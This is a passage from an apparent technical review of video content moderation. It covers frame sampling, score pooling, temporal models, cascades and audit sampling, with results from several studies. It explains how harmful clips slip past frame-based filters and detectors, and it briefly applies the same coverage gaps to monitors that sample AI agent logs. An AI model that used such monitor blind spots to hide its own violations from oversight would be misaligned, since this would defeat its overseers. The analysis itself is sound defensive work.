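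The gains also require computation that the frame counts leave out. At FORTE's usual setting of one scored frame every two seconds, an hour-long video needs 1,800 scores to select 64 frames. A moderation service with enough compute to run a model on 1,800 frames could run its violation classifier on them instead. Selection makes sense there only if the final model needs much more compute per frame than the scorer.

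### SafeWatch

*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) applies selection to moderation. Its model takes a video and an operator's written rules in six categories, such as violence and sexual content, and returns a verdict on each category and an explanation. It first selects frames, then parts of frames.

SafeWatch first uses a small network to divide the video into events. An event can span several shots, as when a film shows one fight from three angles. To train the network, Chen and colleagues ran an existing shot detector on 742 videos, and people corrected the results, mostly by merging shots. On 74 videos held back for testing, the network had an F1 score of 94.6 out of 100, compared with 87.8 for the better of two general shot detectors. F1 falls when a detector misses boundaries or reports false ones. SafeWatch then takes one frame per event, on the grounds that unsafe behaviour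 is usually consistent within an event.

The model next turns each frame into a few hundred visual tokens, each standing for a small part of the picture. For every rule, it calculates how strongly each token relates to that rule compared with the others. It keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, and keeps more of them for rules that match the video better overall. In the following results, accuracy is the average over the six categories.

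| Version | Accuracy | Time per video |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens discarded | 69.9% | 4.2 seconds |
| Standard setting | 72.6% | 3.9 seconds |
| 95 per cent discarded | 65.3% | 3.8 seconds |
| 99 per cent discarded | 55.9% | 3.7 seconds |

Accuracy drops by less than one point even when the model discards 90 per cent of its visual tokens, so most of them contribute little to the verdict. But discarding them saves only 0.3 seconds, or about 7 per cent. The model has to process every visual token once before it can select which to discard, so that first pass takes the same computation at every setting. Discarding tokens reduces only the computation for writing the answer, by about 10 per cent. Going beyond the standard setting to discard 99 per cent saves another 0.2 seconds but lowers accuracy by almost 17 points.

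In separate tests, Chen and colleagues removed the token selection, the method of encoding the rules and one stage of training. They didn't remove the division into events, so the results don't show whether one frame per event is better than the same number of evenly spaced frames.

### What a selector passes over

These selectors tend to pick frames that look different from their neighbours or match something the operator has described, so a violation that does neither may never reach the final model.

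These methods can miss small changes in a static shot. Suppose a fixed camera films an empty room, and a written threat appears for three seconds in a caption covering 1 per cent of the screen. Only 1 per cent of the pixels change, so the histogram difference is at most 0.02, the same as the ordinary variation in the earlier example. A histogram detector finds no cut, and the caption is unlikely to trigger a keyframe. A question-based selector might find the caption, but only if the question covers written threats and the scoring model can read small text.

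Unforeseen harms are the other example. A selector that searches for weapons and blood will rank a frame showing a house number low, and a monitor that chose steps from an agent log by their similarity to known misbehaviour would have the same gap. The final model might have recognised the problem, but it never receives the frame. This is a coverage miss caused by a recognition error in the selector. Question-answering tests cannot reveal it, because the selector is always given a question that specifies what to look for.

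SafeWatch partly addresses this, because an operator can add a rule without retraining the model. Its accuracy was between 78.5 and 87.8 per cent on rules about child safety, firearms and road accidents, none of which were in its training. However, someone still has to think of the harm and write the rule. Aggressive selection, which discarded 95 per cent of the visual tokens, also lowered accuracy more on the new rules, by 13 points compared with about 7 on the familiar categories.

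A more general safeguard is to choose some frames without regard to content. Lee and Kim's selector spaces half of its frames evenly by default. According to *RIDGE* (2026), BOLT still gives low-scoring frames some chance of being selected. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), which examines how sparse sampling leads models to omit harmful clips, suggests sending randomly chosen frames to a separate image check.

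The protection this gives depends on the number of frames. If a service takes 64 frames from an hour-long video and spaces 32 of them evenly, those 32 are 112.5 seconds apart. They would always catch an unforeseen violation that lasted two minutes, but would catch a four-second one less than 4 per cent of the time. Spacing all 64 evenly would raise that only to about 7 per cent.

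## Combining frames: score pooling and temporal models

After choosing its frames, a moderation service has to reach one verdict on the whole video. The simplest method, score pooling, scores each frame separately and combines the scores by a fixed rule. Volcengine's *Video safety detection* describes a commercial product that works this way. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), even safety systems built on large multimodal models typically treat a video as a series of stills and pool the results.

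A temporal model instead uses the order of the frames or the change between them. It can detect some violations that pooling cannot, but it still depends on the sampled frames.

### Averages and maxima

Suppose a service samples 16 frames and one of them shows violence. The classifier scores that frame 0.95 and each of the others 0.05. The average is (0.95 + 15 × 0.05) / 16, or about 0.11. A harmless video whose frames all score 0.11, perhaps because it is dark and hard to classify, gets the same average.

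Sampling more often does not solve this, because the violent frames remain the same share of the total. With these scores, the sixty-second cartoon with four seconds of violence averages about 0.11 at both one and ten frames per second.

If the service takes the maximum instead, the video scores 0.95 and the violence stands out. The drawback is that a single mistake on any frame now condemns the whole video. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *e* of harmless frames, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* frames is

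1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per frame, a harmless two-minute video sampled once per second has an 11 per cent chance of a false alarm. For an hour-long video, the chance is 97 per cent.

Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true figure is usually lower. A classifier that mistakes ketchup for blood will probably do so for as long as the ketchup is on screen. If the 120 frames came from 12 scenes, and the classifier got either all ten frames of a scene wrong or none, the chance would be only 1.2 per cent. Because the false positive rate for single frames doesn't determine the rate for videos, an operator has to run the whole system on harmless videos of the lengths it usually receives and set the threshold from those results.

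One compromise between the two rules is to require two frames above the threshold, which would cut the 11 per cent to 0.7 per cent if errors were independent. But this would miss any violation that appears in only one sampled frame, and would still flag the ketchup. Another is to average scores over a short moving window and use the highest average. If three neighbouring frames out of 16 score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the overall average is 0.22, but the best five-frame window averages 0.59.

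Tests on deepfakes, which are videos that AI has generated or altered, show how much the best rule depends on the material. *FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six rules: the average, maximum, minimum, median and variance of the frame scores, and the score of one random frame. It measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The best rule differed between detectors. For the RINE detector, AUC was 69 per cent with the variance and 80 per cent with the minimum. The minimum probably worked because most of the fakes were fake throughout, so even their lowest-scoring frame looked suspicious. It would be the worst choice for detecting a brief insert in a genuine video, because a harmless frame would set the score.

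Li and colleagues then retrained the detectors on video frames and added a small model that weighs all six pooled scores. The improved RINE scored 86 per cent on one set of face videos, but 46 per cent when only a fifth of the frames in each fake were forged. The best of the 16 systems in that test scored 77 per cent. Four detectors designed for video lost 18 to 38 points, so taking a whole video as input does not by itself protect a detector from dilution.

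### Models that take several frames at once

Early temporal models recognised actions in short clips. Temporal segment networks, introduced in 2016, divided a video into equal segments, took a short snippet from each and usually averaged the results. This covered the whole video with little computation, but averaging discarded the order of the segments. SlowFast, introduced in 2019, ran two networks in parallel. One processed a few frames in detail to identify objects and settings, while a much smaller one processed many more frames to follow movement.

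Newer systems often use video language models, which take frames and written instructions and answer in text. The model cuts each frame into small square patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into tokens, which the language model processes in time order.

Long videos produce too many tokens, so the model has to compress them. In an invented example, a model cuts a frame of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so the frame takes 256 tokens. A budget of 32,000 tokens then holds 125 frames, or about two minutes of video at one frame per second. Merging neighbouring frames in pairs would raise that to 250 frames, and reducing each frame to 16 tokens instead would raise it to 2,000.

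Compression lets a model cover more frames, but with less detail in each. With 16 tokens per frame, each token represents a sixteenth of the picture. A threatening caption that covers 1 per cent of the screen would fill less than a sixth of one token's area, so the model might not be able to read it. This would be a recognition miss, because the sample included the right frame but the model lost the evidence while processing it. Merging frames in pairs can similarly blur a flash that appears in only one of the two. SafeWatch, described in the previous section, discards tokens instead of merging them. This preserves detail in the tokens it keeps, but it can lose the evidence if it discards the wrong ones.

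A temporal component may also fail to learn anything useful. *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) compared averaging with a small recurrent network, which processes frames in sequence, on deepfake detection. The network did no better than averaging. It learned to give every video the more common label, and its AUC stayed near chance throughout training. One failed training run is weak evidence against temporal models in general, but it is a good reason for an operator to compare such a model with a simple average before adopting it.

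### Harm that no single frame shows

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, measured how often harmful AI-generated clips pass a filter that scores frames separately. They took 123 descriptions of harmful content from an existing safety benchmark. Of these, 52 describe an action whose individual stages look harmless, and the other 71 link innocent elements to convey a harmful meaning. They used the video generator LTX-Video to turn the descriptions into clips of 97 frames, about four seconds long.

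The filter took eight evenly spaced frames from each clip, scored them with an image classifier called Q16 and blocked the clip if the highest score exceeded 0.45. Cao and colleagues chose this threshold so that the filter would block 5 per cent of harmless clips. The judge, a video language model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received the same eight frames in order and rated the harm in the clip as a whole. A clip counted as part of the "moderation gap" if the filter passed it but the judge rated it harmful.

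With the benchmark's own wording and four clips per description, at least one clip fell into the gap for 32.7 per cent of the action descriptions. Overall, 26 of the 208 action clips (12.5 per cent) fell into the gap, and none of the clips based on linked meanings did. Rewording the descriptions made no statistically significant difference. Four other video generators had rates between 29 and 46 per cent on the action descriptions.

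A clip could fall into the gap because the filter skipped a frame it would have flagged (a coverage miss) or because every frame looked harmless (a context miss). To separate the two, Cao and colleagues regenerated the 107 clips that had fallen into the gap across all the wordings and scored every frame. In 35 clips, about a third, at least one unsampled frame exceeded the threshold. In the other 72, all 97 frames in each clip passed.

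Denser checking therefore recovered a third of these misses but took about 12 times as many classifier calls. It would probably also block more harmless clips at the same threshold, because the highest of 97 scores is at least as high as the highest of any eight of them. A stronger image model, Qwen2.5-VL, recovered few of the remaining misses. Given single frames from 29 saved clips in which every frame had passed, it flagged seven.

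Cao and colleagues also prove that no threshold can solve the problem. The maximum of a set of scores doesn't depend on their order, so a filter that scores every frame and takes the maximum classifies a clip and a shuffled copy of it the same way. If only the original is harmful, one of the two classifications must be wrong. The proof also covers averages and any video model that pools information from frames without regard to order.

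Some video models are almost this insensitive to frame order. X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a text, gave 168 real action clips an average score of 0.2429 with their frames in the right order and 0.2430 with the frames shuffled.

The researchers then showed 61 clips from the gap and 64 harmless clips made by the same generator to 110 people. Each person saw clips presented in only one way and rated the harm from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block.

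| What people saw | Blocked, clips from the gap | Blocked, harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Video with frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Video reversed | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The result for the eight stills is the most useful for a moderation service. The judge had received the same frames that the filter scored. Most of the information people needed was therefore already in the sample, and the filter lost it by scoring each frame alone. The reversed videos show that direction matters too, since reversing a clip keeps every frame next to the same neighbours.

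People judging single frames blocked 13.7 per cent of frames from missed clips with an unsampled unsafe frame, but 5.4 per cent from missed clips in which every frame had passed. The second rate is statistically indistinguishable from the 4.6 per cent for harmless clips.

As a possible remedy, Cao and colleagues used the judge's whole-clip score as a detector. It distinguished clips in the gap from their shuffled copies with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for people and 0.50 for frame-by-frame scoring. This result is partly circular, because the same judge had selected the clips. The judge was less sensitive to order than people were, calling 54 per cent of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of viewers did so for only 11 per cent. The detector's AUC fell to 0.52 on clips adapted to evade it. Combining it with the frame filter kept the share of these clips that got through near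 30 per cent, because harm that survives shuffling tends to be visible in individual frames. Cao and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary harmless videos the detector would block.

The filter was reconstructed from public tools because no company discloses exactly how its own works, and the study tested no commercial service. The filter's threshold was set using only 30 harmless clips. Resampling those clips gave thresholds from 0.28 to 0.88, which moved the headline figure of 32.7 per cent to between 27 and 62 per cent. Viewers confirmed 87 per cent of the judge's verdicts of "harmful" on clips shown in order, which would lower the headline figure to 28.5 per cent.

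The split of one third coverage misses and two thirds context misses applies only to this material. The benchmark uses descriptions whose harm lies in a sequence, and the clips were so short that eight frames amounted to two per second. On a platform that samples a ten-minute video every ten seconds, coverage misses would probably make up a much larger share.

### Linking people and objects across frames

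A video language model must infer which details in different frames belong together. *VSG-Safe* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes a system that records these links explicitly. In its main example, the camera moves from one person to a knife and then to a second person. No frame shows both people, so a viewer has to infer the threat from all three views.

VSG-Safe builds a scene graph, a network in which people and objects are points and the relations between them are lines. It works in four steps:

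1. It outlines each person or object in every frame and gives it a lasting identity, so that someone who leaves the picture and returns remains the same point.
2. A vision-language model describes each one's attributes, such as "bloody" or "nude".
3. Another model predicts relations, such as "hold" or "aim", including relations between things that never share a frame.
4. A small graph network classifies the result as safe or unsafe. One part analyzes the attributes and another the relations, and a learned weight decides how much each contributes.

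Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 340 AI-generated videos, half of them unsafe. They grouped the videos by whether the relevant content fits in a single frame, develops over neighbouring frames, or is spread across separate scenes with unrelated footage between them. The table gives recall.

| System | One frame is enough | Neighbouring frames | Separate scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 84% | 21% | 28% |
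| Tencent's commercial tool | 81% | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen-VL | 97% | 83% | 65% |
| VSG-Safe | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Recall alone would make UGCG-Guard, another system in the comparison, look better than it was. It found 89 per cent of the unsafe videos with separate scenes, but its accuracy on that group was only 51 per cent because it flagged so many safe ones. VSG-Safe's accuracy there was 95 per cent. Across the whole set, VSG-Safe's F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 97.6 out of 100, compared with 81.4 for the best competitor, Qwen-VL.

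The relations account for much of this result. Removing them from the graph lowered accuracy by 36 points, while removing the attributes lowered it by 17. The choice of final classifier mattered less, since GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 99.4 when it received the graphs as text instead. Adding scene graphs to Qwen-VL's instructions raised its accuracy from 43 to 95 per cent on 42 videos, although Zhang and colleagues had chosen these because existing models did badly on them.

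The size of VSG-Safe's lead depends heavily on the test. Zhang and colleagues trained parts of it on AI-generated video but ran most competitors as published. Its F1 score fell to 78.5 on an older set of blurry generated clips that averaged only 16 frames each, though it still came first. On real footage of violence, its accuracy was 97.4 per cent, compared with 96.8 for Qwen-VL. For an operator that moderates mostly real uploads, these results give little reason to prefer scene graphs to a good video language model, except perhaps cost. VSG-Safe's graph network is small, and the full system takes about 0.12 seconds per frame. That is half the time Qwen-VL takes as a commercial service, but 15 times as long as Q16 takes.

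The system also depends on how well it outlines and identifies objects. It sometimes mistook a remote control for a gun, and if it misses an object altogether, the graph has no point for it. Zhang and colleagues report that complete misses mainly affect brief insertions, since the system has several chances to detect longer content.

### When to add frames and when to use their order

A temporal model can only connect events that appear in its sample, and it often needs more frames than a single-image classifier. A still of two people at the edge of a railway platform may not show whether one is pushing the other or pulling them back. The model needs at least two frames from the event to tell the difference. If frames are *D* seconds apart and the event lasts *d* seconds, the chance of getting at least two is zero when *d* is no longer than *D*, *d/D* − 1 when *d* is between *D* and 2*D*,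 and one when *d* is at least 2*D*. A 1.5-second push has a 50% chance of appearing in two frames when sampled at one frame per second, and always appears in at least two at two frames per second.

Harm spread over several scenes is even harder to capture. In the earlier example, a video shows a street door, a photograph of a woman and a card that says when she is home. If each appears for three seconds and the service samples every five, each has a 60 per cent chance of being sampled. If their timings are unrelated, the sample includes all three only 22 per cent of the time. A similar calculation applies when an agent's violation consists of several steps. Sampling the video once per second would capture all three scenes, but the service would still need a model that can connect them.

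Even with enough frames in the right order, a model can fail to recognise what they show. In *Same Clip, Different Moment*, six leading models received 31 ordered frames from each five-second stretch of real accident footage, and three people rated the same frames. Half a second before the accident, people warned 84 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 19 per cent for Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL. Claude Opus 5.5 erred in the other direction, warning in 57 per cent of clips one second before the annotated start of the hazard, compared with 25 per cent for people.

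The same study tested whether the warnings depended on the hazard by digitally removing the road user responsible. In the 81 clips where reviewers confirmed that the removal had worked, GPT-6 Astra's warning rate was 77 percentage points lower than when the road user had only changed colour. Opus 5.5 still warned in 25 of the 81, and a person who had not seen the originals agreed with only three of those warnings. Sampling frames more often or putting them in the correct order would not remove such errors, so the operator would need a better model or a different threshold.

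An operator can examine the violations its system missed to find out whether it needs better sampling, a temporal model, or both. The first step is to score every frame of each missed video, as Cao and colleagues did. If the classifier flags a frame that the sample left out, denser or better-placed sampling would have caught the violation. If it flags nothing, the operator can show people the sampled frames in order. If they recognise the harm, a temporal model could in principle recognise it from the same frames. If they recognise it only in the full video, the model would also need more frames.

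Sometimes people will not recognise the harm even then. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) tests separately for directly observable harm, messages that a viewer can infer from the clip, and questions that require knowledge from outside it. A film of a woman leaving her house may be harmless if she posted it herself and dangerous if a former partner did, and no selection of frames can show who posted it.

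## Screening in stages: cheap checks first

Models that connect events across frames usually cost much more to run than single-image classifiers. A platform can reduce this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens every video and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive second stage.

### What a cascade saves and what it loses

Suppose the first stage costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per video, the second costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the first passes on a share *q* of all videos. On average,

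cost per video = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *q* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

The cascade catches a violation only if both stages flag it. If the first stage passes on a share *r*<sub>1</sub> of violations, and the second flags a share *r*<sub>2</sub> of the violations it receives, then

recall = *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub>

The same formulas apply to staged monitors for agent logs.

In an invented example, a platform receives a million videos a day, and 1,000 of them break its rules. The first stage costs $100 per million videos and the second costs $10,000 per million. The first stage passes on 50,000 videos, including 800 of the violations, and the second flags 90 per cent of those violations. Together the two stages cost $600 a day, compared with $10,000 for running the second stage on every video. They catch 720 violations, a recall of 72 per cent.

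The first stage filters out 200 of the 280 missed violations, so even a perfect second stage could raise recall only to 80 per cent. Lowering the first stage's threshold might help more. If the first stage passed on 100,000 videos, including 920 violations, the original second stage would catch 828 of those violations and the daily cost would rise to $1,100.

The operator has to measure *r*<sub>2</sub> on violations that the first stage sends to the second. If the operator instead tests each model on all violations, and finds a recall of 80 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for the second, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the second model misses only violations that the first also misses, and 70 per cent if the two never miss the same violation.

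A cascade also reduces false alarms, because it flags a harmless video only if both stages make a mistake. In the example, 49,200 of the 50,000 videos passed on are harmless. If the second stage wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, it raises 984 false alarms a day, compared with almost 20,000 if it checked every video at the same error rate. The real difference would probably be smaller, since the harmless videos that reach the second stage look most like violations.

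Neither stage can flag something that the sampled frames leave out. Sampling one frame per second catches half of all half-second flashes. If both stages use that rate and recognise sampled flashes as reliably as other violations, the cascade's recall for flashes is half of 72 per cent, or 36 per cent.

The saving depends on how well the first stage identifies the items that need a closer look. In *Stable Curves, Unstable Items* (2026), a model answered general questions about videos from 16 frames, then from 32 and finally from 128, stopping once it was confident enough. It stopped early on 37.5 per cent of questions, used 87 frames on average and got 76.5 per cent right. A perfect rule for choosing between 16 and 128 frames would have used 58 on average and got 78.8 per cent right.

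### Two cascades for short videos

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade at TikTok. The first stage, a router, represents each video as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar videos. It compares each new video with "seed" videos that represent known risks, and passes on those that are close enough to a seed. In the second stage, a multimodal language model answers yes or no to whether the video breaks a rule, and the probability of its answer serves as a score.

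The router removed 97.5 per cent of the traffic. In a live experiment on 12 kinds of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41 per cent. Precision, the share of actions that were correct, improved by 19 per cent, so the system caught more real violations.

Wang and colleagues report that the cascade uses 1.5 per cent of the computation needed to run the language model on every video. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because if 2.5 per cent of videos reach the language model, the figure should be at least 2.5 per cent, plus the computation for the router. They do not explain the difference, though the saving is large either way.

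They also tested the language model on 50,000 labelled videos, where its best F1 score was 61.3 out of 100, compared with 36.8 for a conventional classifier. But they drew these videos from the router's output, so the test measures only how well the second stage classifies the videos it receives, not how many violations the router discarded. In the invented example, such a test would measure the second stage's 90 per cent recall but not the first stage's 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss violations.

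The language model was trained on moderation examples with the same distribution as the router's output. If TikTok later made the router less strict, the model would receive kinds of video that were less common in its training data.

A similarity search works best on variations of content the platform already knows about. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe such a search at TikTok in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*. On three harmful trends with 486 videos in total, it found 96 to 100 per cent of the videos, while the existing classifier found at most about 2 per cent. They do not say how they counted each trend's videos, and any that nobody found would lower both figures. The search could respond to a new trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier took five days on average. But someone or something still has to find the first examples, and a router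 that relies on these seeds is likely to discard a violation that resembles none of them.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has also built a cascade that runs a fairly large model on every video. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVID*, describe how it works:

1. The system takes evenly spaced frames from the video, and a vision-language model writes a caption that mentions possible violations.
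2. A filter combines the caption with the title, on-screen text and other signals, and passes on risky videos.
3. A smaller language model decides whether the video breaks a rule.
4. Another version of that model looks up the three most similar cases among about 100,000 past violations, to catch some that the first decision misses.

The captioning model costs about $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1, both older commercial models. The captioning model runs on every video, so its cost is part of *c*<sub>1</sub>, and a stricter filter would not reduce it.

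In a simulation, the new system reduced the rate of missed violations, weighted by views, from 0.255 to 0.146 per cent. If the rate is a share of all views, it fell from 2,550 to 1,460 per million. The "overkill rate", a measure of mistaken enforcement, also fell, from 35.4 to 22.3 per cent, so the system did not catch more violations just by flagging more videos.

Yang and colleagues also report the filter's own recall, which the TikTok study did not. The filter caught 78.2 per cent of violations with the captioning model's help and 72.3 per cent without it. At the higher figure, the later stages could catch at most 78.2 per cent of all violations. The threshold was strict for a first stage, since 65 per cent of the videos it flagged were real violations. A looser threshold would raise that limit but send more harmless videos to the decision models.

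Some evidence is lost even earlier, because the captions omit it. In a test of caption quality, they covered only 54 per cent of the events that put videos in violation, about the same share as Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions. The filter's other signals can make up for some of these omissions.

### First stages that give a verdict

In these two systems, the first stage can clear a video, but only a later stage can flag it. In SafeLens, the staged system from Nahin and colleagues, the fast path can do both.

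The fast path runs a vision-language model over the frames once, without generating text. A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal state and assigns a probability to "safe" and to each of six kinds of violation. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, that answer is final. Otherwise, a second model describes each frame, and the vision-language model uses those descriptions and the probe's scores to reason in writing before it answers.

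The table gives results on 535 AI-generated clips. Accuracy is the average over the seven answers.

| Version | Time per video | Accuracy | Safe clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path only | 0.04 seconds | 73.1% | 12.4% |
| Slow path only | 5.02 seconds | 76.7% | 21.6% |
| Both paths | 1.76 seconds | 76.7% | 20.5% |

The two-path system was as accurate as the slow path alone and took about a third of the time. That time fits the formula if about 34 per cent of clips took the slow path.

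The system's advantage over the fast path alone is less clear. It raised accuracy on misinformation from 52 to 76 per cent but wrongly flagged many more safe clips. Safe clips count for only one seventh of the average, whereas nearly all videos on most platforms are harmless. At these error rates, the fast path alone would make fewer mistakes overall on such platforms, although it would miss more violations.

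The threshold controls how many of the fast path's errors become final. On 644 real videos, the fast path settled 67.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.9, with 94.9 per cent accuracy. That leaves about 22 wrong answers that the slow path never checked. At 0.6, the fast path settled 92.6 per cent with 87.1 per cent accuracy, leaving about 77 errors. These counts include every kind of mistake, so they do not show how many violations the fast path marked as safe.

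Matching uploads against known videos is another first stage that can decide whether a video is removed. A program computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each upload and compares it with the hashes of videos that moderators have already removed. The video platform Dailymotion uses hashes to block identical copies of harmful videos. It also checks uploads against outside databases of prohibited material and automatically removes any matches.

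If a video matches nothing, it simply goes on to the next check. A failure to match therefore does not limit recall in the way that a router's mistake does. If matching catches a share *m* of violations and the later cascade catches a share *r* of the rest, then

recall = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 violations in the earlier example are copies of known videos, and matching catches them all. If the cascade still catches 72 per cent of the other 700, the total is 804, and overall recall rises from 72 to about 80 per cent. TikTok's router also compares uploads with known examples, but its cascade does not check videos that match nothing any further. Matching can therefore raise recall or limit it, depending on whether the videos that don't match are still checked.

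Companies share hashes so that when one of them identifies a video, the others can recognise it. GIFCT, an industry body that works against terrorist content, had hashes of about 90,000 distinct videos in its shared database in 2022. TikTok and Snap were among seven companies that joined in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

Companies can share hashes only if their systems use compatible formats. The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, has had to convert hashes of known child sexual abuse videos so that more companies could use them. Its report *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* says the project has hashed more than 784,000 videos, over 435,000 of them in 2025. Previously unseen abuse is harder to detect than known material, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*.

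User reports can also act as a first stage. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which a model checked only videos with more than five reports. The rate of user reports fell by 24 per cent on one of the company's apps and 19 per cent on another. This kind of screening needs little computing, but people see the video before the model checks it. The test used reports both to select videos and to measure success, so it could not detect harm that viewers did not report.

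### Random checks of what the cascade lets through

A cascade's records show what it flagged, but not which discarded videos contained violations. If the router stops recognising a certain kind of violation, fewer of those videos reach the second stage and removals fall. Removals would also fall if users stopped posting such videos, so the operator has to check some of the discarded videos to tell which happened.

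Common summary figures such as accuracy can hide many misses. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show this with a keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95 per cent because most comments were harmless and the filter left them up, but its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, was only 33 per cent. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the term, and Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall.

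The recall here is exact because every comment already had a label. A platform would have to estimate it by having people label a random sample of the items its filter let through. In this case, about 4.1 per cent of the sample would be toxic, which implies about 67,000 misses among the 1.64 million comments left up. Adding the 33,000 toxic comments the filter caught gives a total of about 100,000, so the estimated recall is 33 per cent.

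Checks of this kind can reveal very low recall. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated how many Reddit comments broke norms shared across the site's communities. Moderators had removed only about 5 per cent of the violations in 2016–17 and 11 per cent in 2020.

Misses are usually rare, so estimating their rate takes many labels. Estimating a rate of 4.1 per cent to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,250 random labels. In the invented cascade, the first stage discards 950,000 videos a day, of which 200, or one in 4,750, are violations. Estimating that rate to the same relative precision would take about 456,000 labels.

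The operator could reduce the work by sending a random 1 per cent of discarded videos to the second stage anyway. If *s* is the share of discarded videos checked this way, the cost per video becomes

*c*<sub>1</sub> + (*q* + *s* × (1 − *q*)) × *c*<sub>2</sub>

In the example, this adds 9,500 videos and $95 a day. These videos contain about two violations a day, or 60 a month. With 90 per cent recall, the second stage would flag 54 of them, enough to estimate the number of violations the first stage misses to within roughly 27 per cent. It would also flag about 190 harmless videos a day, so people would have to review the flags. They should also review some of the videos it did not flag, because its recall may be lower on violations that the first stage missed.

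Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate how often users see prohibited content. An item is more likely to enter the daily sample if it has many views or a high risk score, but a small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. The calculation then corrects for the uneven sampling, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much.

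The correction only works if every item can be selected. If the operator sampled only discarded videos with scores just below the threshold, no later adjustment could account for violations that the first stage had scored as completely safe. Wei and colleagues tested a similar method, which groups items by score and samples every group, and found that it could reduce labelling by up to half.

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, which makes daily estimates affordable but introduces labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for a labeller with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

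true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The correction brings the estimate from the earlier example, in which 10,000 sampled agent runs produced 116 flags, back to the true rate of 0.2 per cent. But it is very sensitive to *f*. If the reviewer's false positive rate were 1.1 per cent and the operator assumed 1 per cent, the corrected estimate would be about 0.33 per cent. When violations are this rare, the operator needs either to have people confirm the flags or to measure *f* precisely on a large set of harmless examples.

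## What video moderation misses, and how the misses are measured

An operator that knows how many violations its system misses still has to find out why it misses them. Researchers can investigate the causes by inserting known harmful material into harmless videos and comparing a model's answers with what the videos contain.

### Models that answered "no"

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, a 2025 study from the AI conference AAAI, tested five open models this way. The researchers paired 200 ordinary videos with clips of violence, crime or pornography. In one test, the harmful clip replaced four seconds of the video at a random point. In the other two, the harmful clip appeared in every frame, either in a small corner inset or as a see-through layer over the whole picture. The researchers chose settings at which a person would clearly notice the harmful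 content. They asked each model a question such as "Does this video contain violence?" and counted every "no" as an omission.

When the harm lasted four seconds, the models omitted it in 78 to 100 per cent of videos, depending on the model and the category. The table averages the results across the three categories. Its third column applies the coverage formula to a two-minute video, close to the length of the study's examples.

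| Model | Usual number of frames | Chance of sampling the four seconds | Omitted, four seconds | Omitted, corner of every frame | Omitted, layer over every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | One per second | 100% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 4 to 64 | 13% to 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 4 to 64 | 13% to 100% | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 8 or 16 | 27% or 53% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
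| ShareGPT4Video | 16 keyframes | Depends on the selection | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The researchers name sparse sampling as one of three causes. By the formula, though, a model that recognised every harmful frame it received would omit only 47 per cent of the clips if it were given 16 frames from a two-minute video, or 73 per cent if it were given eight. VideoLLaMA2, which usually takes eight or 16 frames, omitted 97 per cent.

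Sampling explains even less of LLaVA-Video's result. At one frame per second, every sample would contain about four harmful frames, yet the model omitted 95 per cent of the clips. The table lists the models' published frame counts, and the tests may have used others. But 30 or more frames from a two-minute video would always include at least one from a four-second clip.

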